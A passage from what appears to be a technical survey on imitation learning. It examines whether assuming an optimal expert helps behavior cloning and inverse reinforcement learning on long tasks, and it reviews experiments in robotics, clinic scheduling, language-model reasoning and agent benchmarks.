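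When noise is injected, the recording contains the intended action, so the learner doesn't have to work it out from a recorded slip, as it did in the cases at the start of this section. In the running-sum task, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* found that a little noise sometimes made cloning learn faster than clean solutions did, but more noise ruined learning.

Noise injection also depends on an expert who can recover. Zhang and colleagues assume that the effect of a disturbance fades over time under the expert's control. In the ditch task the effect never fades, so the expert cannot demonstrate a recovery.

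## Tests of practical benefit

The theorems predict that an optimal expert should help behavior cloning learn faster if the expert randomizes. They also predict that the benefit to a learner that knows the transitions should grow as the task gets longer. Published experiments test these predictions only in part.

### What a direct test requires

A direct test of whether it helps to assume the expert is optimal would use two drivers who toss a coin at every fork. One chooses between two equally good roads, and the other between a good road and a bad one. They pass the same forks and follow equally simple rules, so they differ only in how good their choices are. The test would record both drivers on tasks of, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and train two learners on each set of recordings. One learner would consider only reward functions under which the driver is optimal, and the other would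 consider all reward functions.

Comparing the same learner's imitation gap on the optimal and suboptimal drivers would measure the benefit of optimal data. Training both learners on the optimal driver's recordings, then comparing the one that assumes optimality with the one that doesn't, would measure the benefit of the assumption. Either benefit would matter most for long tasks if it grew with the number of steps. Both drivers have to randomize their actions, because a deterministic driver is quick to clone whether or not it drives well. The test should also measure total reward, because a learner that copies a bad driver perfectly has no imitation gap but still drives badly.

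No experiment found in the literature does all of this. Each of the closest ones varies only the horizon, the expert or the method.

### Longer tasks

Foster and colleagues varied the horizon directly. Their experts were neural networks. Each clone started from random weights but had the same architecture as its expert, so the policy class contained the expert's policy. They rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was at most 1 at every horizon.

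Two of the tasks get longer without getting harder. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure earns reward for staying upright and moving right. BeamRider is an Atari shooting game. As the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps, the clone's gap stayed about the same on Walker2d and shrank slightly on BeamRider.

A constant rescaled gap still means that the loss grows in proportion to the horizon. If the reward per step is at most 1, a rescaled gap of 0.05 is a loss of 2.5 over 50 steps and 25 over 500. If the loss had grown quadratically, the rescaled gap would have been ten times as large at 500 steps as at 50. Foster and colleagues suggest that results on BeamRider improved because longer episodes contain more data.

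In the language task, by contrast, the gap grew with $H$ when the number of demonstrations was fixed. A small transformer received the beginning of a string of brackets and had to close every open bracket in the right order, which took exactly $H$ more symbols. The reward was 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise.

Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to the expert's policy, which must be more complex for longer strings. They measured complexity roughly, using the logarithm of the product of the expert network's weight norms, and found that it rose with $H$. They repeated the measurement on a driving game in which a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles and a collision permanently ends its progress. There the measure rose much less, and the gap grew only slightly. This fits their theory, in which the horizon can matter through the size of the policy class, but two tasks and an indirect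 measure of complexity are weak evidence.

These experiments provide little evidence about optimality. The Walker2d and BeamRider experts were trained by reinforcement learning, which doesn't guarantee an optimal policy. The driving expert was probably the closest to optimal, since it learned from 20,000 episodes of an optimal policy, yet its clone was the one whose gap grew slightly. On Walker2d and BeamRider, Foster and colleagues also made the experts deterministic by always using their most likely action. This removed the variance through which an expert's quality affects cloning, so a better or worse expert might have made no difference.

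Cloning doesn't always perform this well on locomotion. In the Hopper experiment with a single demonstration, the performance gap between the clone and the expert grew much faster than the horizon.

### Better and worse experts

Optimization software lets researchers adjust an expert's quality almost at will. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, did this for a clinic that assigns patients to physicians as the patients call. About 100 patients call in each episode, and four physicians have 300 minutes each. The penalty is 200 for turning away an urgent patient and 50 for turning away any other patient, with smaller penalties for assigning someone to a physician they didn't prefer. Urgent patients tend to call late, so a good policy keeps time free for them.

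The main expert simulates 30 possible futures at each call and uses a solver to find the assignment with the lowest average cost. The solver can stop once it has proved that its solution is within a chosen percentage of the best one. Gawas and colleagues used DAgger to train a small neural network on this expert's decisions, with four values of this percentage, and tested the resulting policies on 1,000 new episodes.

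| Solver tolerance | Average cost of the learned policy | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,670.8 | 99.4 |
| 2% | 1,674.2 | 45.2 |
| 5% | 1,686.8 | 29.8 |
| 10% | 1,715.8 | 26.0 |

Raising the solver's tolerance from 1% to 2% cut the training time by more than half and raised the learned policy's cost by only 0.2%. At 10%, the policy's cost was 2.7% higher, so the expert's quality mattered, though less than the tolerance might suggest. The tolerance is only an upper limit on the solver's error, and many of its solutions may have been better than required.

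Even with no tolerance, this expert would not be optimal, because it plans for 30 sampled futures and assumes all uncertainty resolves after the current decision. Gawas and colleagues left out the exactly optimal policy because it is intractable to compute even for small clinics. Their results therefore compare near-optimal experts with slightly worse ones.

The experiments also varied the number of simulated futures the expert used. Without interaction, a policy trained on an expert with 5 futures cost 1,758 per episode and took 3.8 hours to train. With 30 futures, the cost fell to 1,679, but training took 23.7 hours. With interaction, the 5-future expert produced the better policy during the first three hours of training because it could label more states in that time. When expert decisions are slow to compute, a learner with limited training time may do better with more examples from a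 weaker expert.

The worst policy came from training a network on the decisions of the best-performing expert, which had advance information about which patients would call. That expert's cost was 1,299, compared with 1,647 for the expert with 30 futures, but the network trained on its decisions had a cost of 2,137. The network turned away 15% of urgent patients, compared with 1.2% for the expert, because it had to decide without information about later calls. The network trained on the 30-future expert came within about 31 of that expert's cost.

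DAgger lowered the cost by 8.5% for the network trained on the expert with perfect foresight, and by less than 1% for the others. When the learner used too much time early on, the expert could show it what to do from there. After DAgger, that network's cost was still 1,957.

This experiment isolates the expert's quality better than most. However, its episodes are all about the same length, and none of its methods infers a reward or assumes that the expert is optimal. Gawas and colleagues also caution that the results may not hold for larger problems such as vehicle routing.

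In robotics, a person often demonstrates a task by steering the robot by remote control. The robomimic benchmark (Mandlekar et al., 2021) includes simulated robot-arm tasks with recordings from one proficient operator and from six operators of varying skill. Policies cloned from the proficient operator's recordings generally succeeded more often, although the six operators supplied more recordings. The six also had different styles, which can make a policy harder to learn even if every operator is good, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of skill from that of consistency.

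In the same year, Orsini and colleagues studied adversarial imitation with demonstrations from people and from trained programs. They concluded that machine demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, because an algorithm that works well on machine data can do badly on human data. The experts in the simulated walking and hopping experiments are usually trained programs, so most of those experiments can show only a limited amount about human demonstrators.

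Human demonstrators can be useful without being optimal. *Physical AI* notes that policies trained on recorded human demonstrations have solved tasks on which the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison failed. It also notes that these recordings may contain errors and mixed styles, so a low prediction error on them doesn't guarantee that the robot will complete the task.

### Methods with and without the assumption

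Rajaraman and colleagues predicted in 2021 that methods such as AIRL would do better than GAIL over long horizons. Running AIRL and GAIL on the same tasks at several lengths would test this. Fu and colleagues compared the two without varying task length, so their results neither support nor refute the prediction. The more recent locomotion comparisons that include OPT-AIL and MB-AIL don't test it either, because none of the methods in them assumes an optimal expert.

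The effective-horizon experiments by Xu and colleagues varied how far ahead the inverse method plans, not the length of the task.

Adversarial methods can also fail for reasons unrelated to their assumptions about the expert. *SPLASH!* (2025) presents an inverse reinforcement learning method for long tasks with suboptimal demonstrations. It first models the demonstrators' behavior with plain behavioral cloning, on the grounds that adversarial training often has trouble converging and tends to do poorly on complex tasks such as Atari games. If AIRL lost to another method on such a task, unstable training would be as likely an explanation as a wrong assumption.

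There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from soft optimality alone. In a maximum-entropy method, the average shortfall of a soft-optimal expert equals the log loss of cloning. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the starting state and the transitions contain no randomness, the equality holds for every single recording:

$$\max_\pi\big[J_r(\pi)+\mathrm{Ent}(\pi)\big]-\sum_{h=1}^{H}r_h(s_h,a_h)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\pi^r_h(a_h\mid s_h)}.$$

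The left side is what the inverse method minimizes over rewards $r$, and the right side is what cloning minimizes over the corresponding soft-optimal policies $\pi^r$. The two methods therefore choose the same policy from any finite set of recordings. In a random environment, the equation gains an extra term that depends on luck in the recorded transitions, such as traffic sending 55 of 100 drives onto the slow road, but this term averages out with enough data.

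The equivalence between inverse methods and cloning assumes that both search the same policies and find the exact optimum. An inverse method can outperform a clone if its rewards are simpler than the policies the clone would search, or if interacting with the environment improves training. The soft-optimality assumption alone would not explain this advantage.

### Reasoning from expert answers

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is behavior cloning with log loss, where each token is an action. Text generation has no random transitions once the question is fixed, so the equivalence applies if the model's practice answers are to the recorded questions. Several recent studies have nevertheless found that inverse or adversarial methods outperform fine-tuning on the same demonstrations.

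Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, trained models on questions paired with expert answers. In their method, RARO, the same language model acts as both answerer and critic. The answerer reasons about a question and then answers it. The critic compares this answer with the expert's and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The answerer earns a reward when the critic picks the wrong answer, and a smaller one for a tie.

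The tests of RARO used Countdown, where the model combines four numbers to make 24, and DeepMath, a collection of harder math problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by model size, in billions of parameters. The last column gives the results for reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers.

| Task | Fine-tuning | RARO | With an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
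| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

The models also wrote poems, and GPT-5 compared each with an expert's poem. The 7B model won 25% of these comparisons after RARO and 5.9% after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning was at a disadvantage here because the demonstrations contained only answers, so the fine-tuned model learned to answer directly, while RARO let the model reason first. On DeepMath, the 7B model was slightly more accurate before fine-tuning (44.2%) than after it. A fairer comparison is with a method that rewards the model for reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable. That method reached 49.3%, closing nearly half of the gap between fine-tuning and RARO.

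On Countdown, RARO's advantage depended on how long the model could reason. With 256 tokens, RARO solved 33.1% of the problems, fewer than the fine-tuned model. With 4,096 tokens, it solved 61.3%, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7%. This differs from the predicted advantage over long horizons because only the model's own reasoning got longer, while the expert's answers stayed the same.

RARO doesn't need the expert to be optimal. Cai and colleagues start from the same aim as fine-tuning, which is to make the expert's answers as probable as possible. Calculating those probabilities directly would mean adding up every line of reasoning that could lead to each answer, so they use a learned reward instead. RARO's advantage is therefore better evidence for the value of practice and reasoning than for any assumption about the expert. The advantage also depends on techniques that keep the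 training stable. Without the store of past answers that the critic reviews, the 1.5B model's accuracy on DeepMath fell to 35.4%, about the same as with fine-tuning.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave both methods the expert's full reasoning, which removes this disadvantage. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a critic to tell good solutions from bad ones. The model's solution counts as good if its final answer matches the expert's and bad otherwise. The critic's training data also includes expert solutions with inserted errors, which count as bad.

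R-AIRL therefore uses something like the expert-optimality assumption. If the expert is always right and each question has a single correct answer, comparing answers with the expert's works as well as an answer checker. If the expert is wrong, the critic learns to reject correct solutions. Fine-tuning on a wrong solution also does harm, but it doesn't involve judging the model's other answers.

The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning and then after R-AIRL, for the version whose critic scores only the end of each solution. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and MedReason contains medical questions.

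| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.1 → 85.8 | 66.6 → 80.6 | 76.6 → 90.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.1 → 48.5 | 47.2 → 43.3 | 53.9 → 55.6 |
| MedReason | 65.4 → 67.1 | 79.5 → 77.6 | 67.4 → 68.9 |

R-AIRL was ahead in seven of the nine cases, but only the gains on GSM8K are large. The other four gains are below 2 points, with margins of error about as large. Humans wrote the demonstrations for GSM8K, while language models wrote those for the other two tasks. Human solutions may be harder for a model to learn from by copying, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to tell.

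Scoring every token made training less stable, although in principle it should help most in long solutions, because the scores can show where the reasoning went wrong. On GSM8K, the Qwen2.5 model reached only 38.4% with this method, far below its score with fine-tuning. Fanconi and colleagues suggest that the critic's errors on individual tokens add noise to the reward. They did not test tasks with long contexts.

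The learned reward has uses that a cloned policy lacks. In 26 of 27 settings, using the critic to choose one of 16 solutions written by the model gave higher accuracy than choosing one at random.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for a separate critic in *Beyond Imitation*. They prove that fine-tuning is a special case of an inverse method, so a fine-tuned model already implies a reward for each token. They extract this reward and train the model further on it. The resulting model consistently follows instructions better than the fine-tuned model. Both models learned from the same demonstrations, so the improvement must come from how the method uses them. One possible reason is that maximizing the reward favors the responses that are already most likely under the model, much as a learner can beat the noisy driver by never taking the center road.

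*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to GAIL. Its method trains a student model to write answers that a critic can't distinguish from a teacher's, whether or not the teacher's answers are good. Fanconi and colleagues avoid this kind of critic because it can learn to recognize the expert's style instead of sound reasoning.

### Agents on longer tasks

Agent tasks are closer to the long-horizon problems in the theory, since a model takes many actions and each one can change the situation it faces next. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) starts with a fine-tuned model and returns it to the situations in the expert's recordings. The model proposes several actions in each situation, and the method trains it to prefer the expert's action to the most probable alternative it proposed.

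The method assumes that the expert's action is better than the alternative, which is a stronger assumption than cloning requires. Suppose the expert goes north and the model would have gone south. The method makes south less likely even if the two roads are equally good. This does no harm if the expert is optimal, because north is then a best choice. If the expert is the driver who always takes the center road, the method would push the model away from better roads, as would cloning.

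Chen and Yuille used three benchmarks to compare their method with fine-tuning. StableToolBench tests the use of software tools, and Mind2Web tests individual steps on websites. In the retail part of τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer over many turns. The method also rewrites each recording in several formats, so the fairest comparison is with fine-tuning on the same rewritten data. The table shows success rates for a 9-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs.

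| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on rewritten data | Agentic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench | 78.5 | 92.2 | 94.1 |
| Mind2Web | 45.6 | 52.4 | 64.4 |
| τ-bench retail | 21.7 | 23.8 | 41.4 |

On τ-bench, Agentic-DPO also matched reinforcement learning with actual practice on the task, which reached 40.0%. Its lead over fine-tuning on the rewritten data was larger on τ-bench than on the other two benchmarks, and the same was true for the 2B and 4B models. This would be expected if the assumption helped most on long tasks, but the benchmarks differ in much more than length, and the 9B model had little room left to improve on StableToolBench.

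The benefit may not come from the expert-optimality assumption, either. Chen and Yuille prove that at the start of preference training, when the alternatives are random samples from the model, the new objective changes the action probabilities in the same direction as fine-tuning. The model's own mistakes contain no new information about the expert, and may help simply by concentrating training on the errors the model is most likely to make.

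Agentic-DPO trains only in situations that the expert reached, so it can't teach the model to recover from situations reached only through its own mistakes. Interactive methods can, and they also improve agents. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) reports relative gains over ordinary imitation of 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter model on a benchmark of real software bugs. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) lets the student and the teacher take turns acting and trains the student on the teacher's choices. Its 4-billion-parameter agent solved 27.3% of software tasks, more than representative published agents twice its size.

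A direct test with language models would be fairly easy to set up. The teacher is a program, so an experimenter can make it worse by a chosen amount, as the noisy-teacher experiments did, and choose tasks of any length. Those experiments didn't include a method that assumes an optimal teacher, and the studies of such methods didn't vary the teacher's quality.
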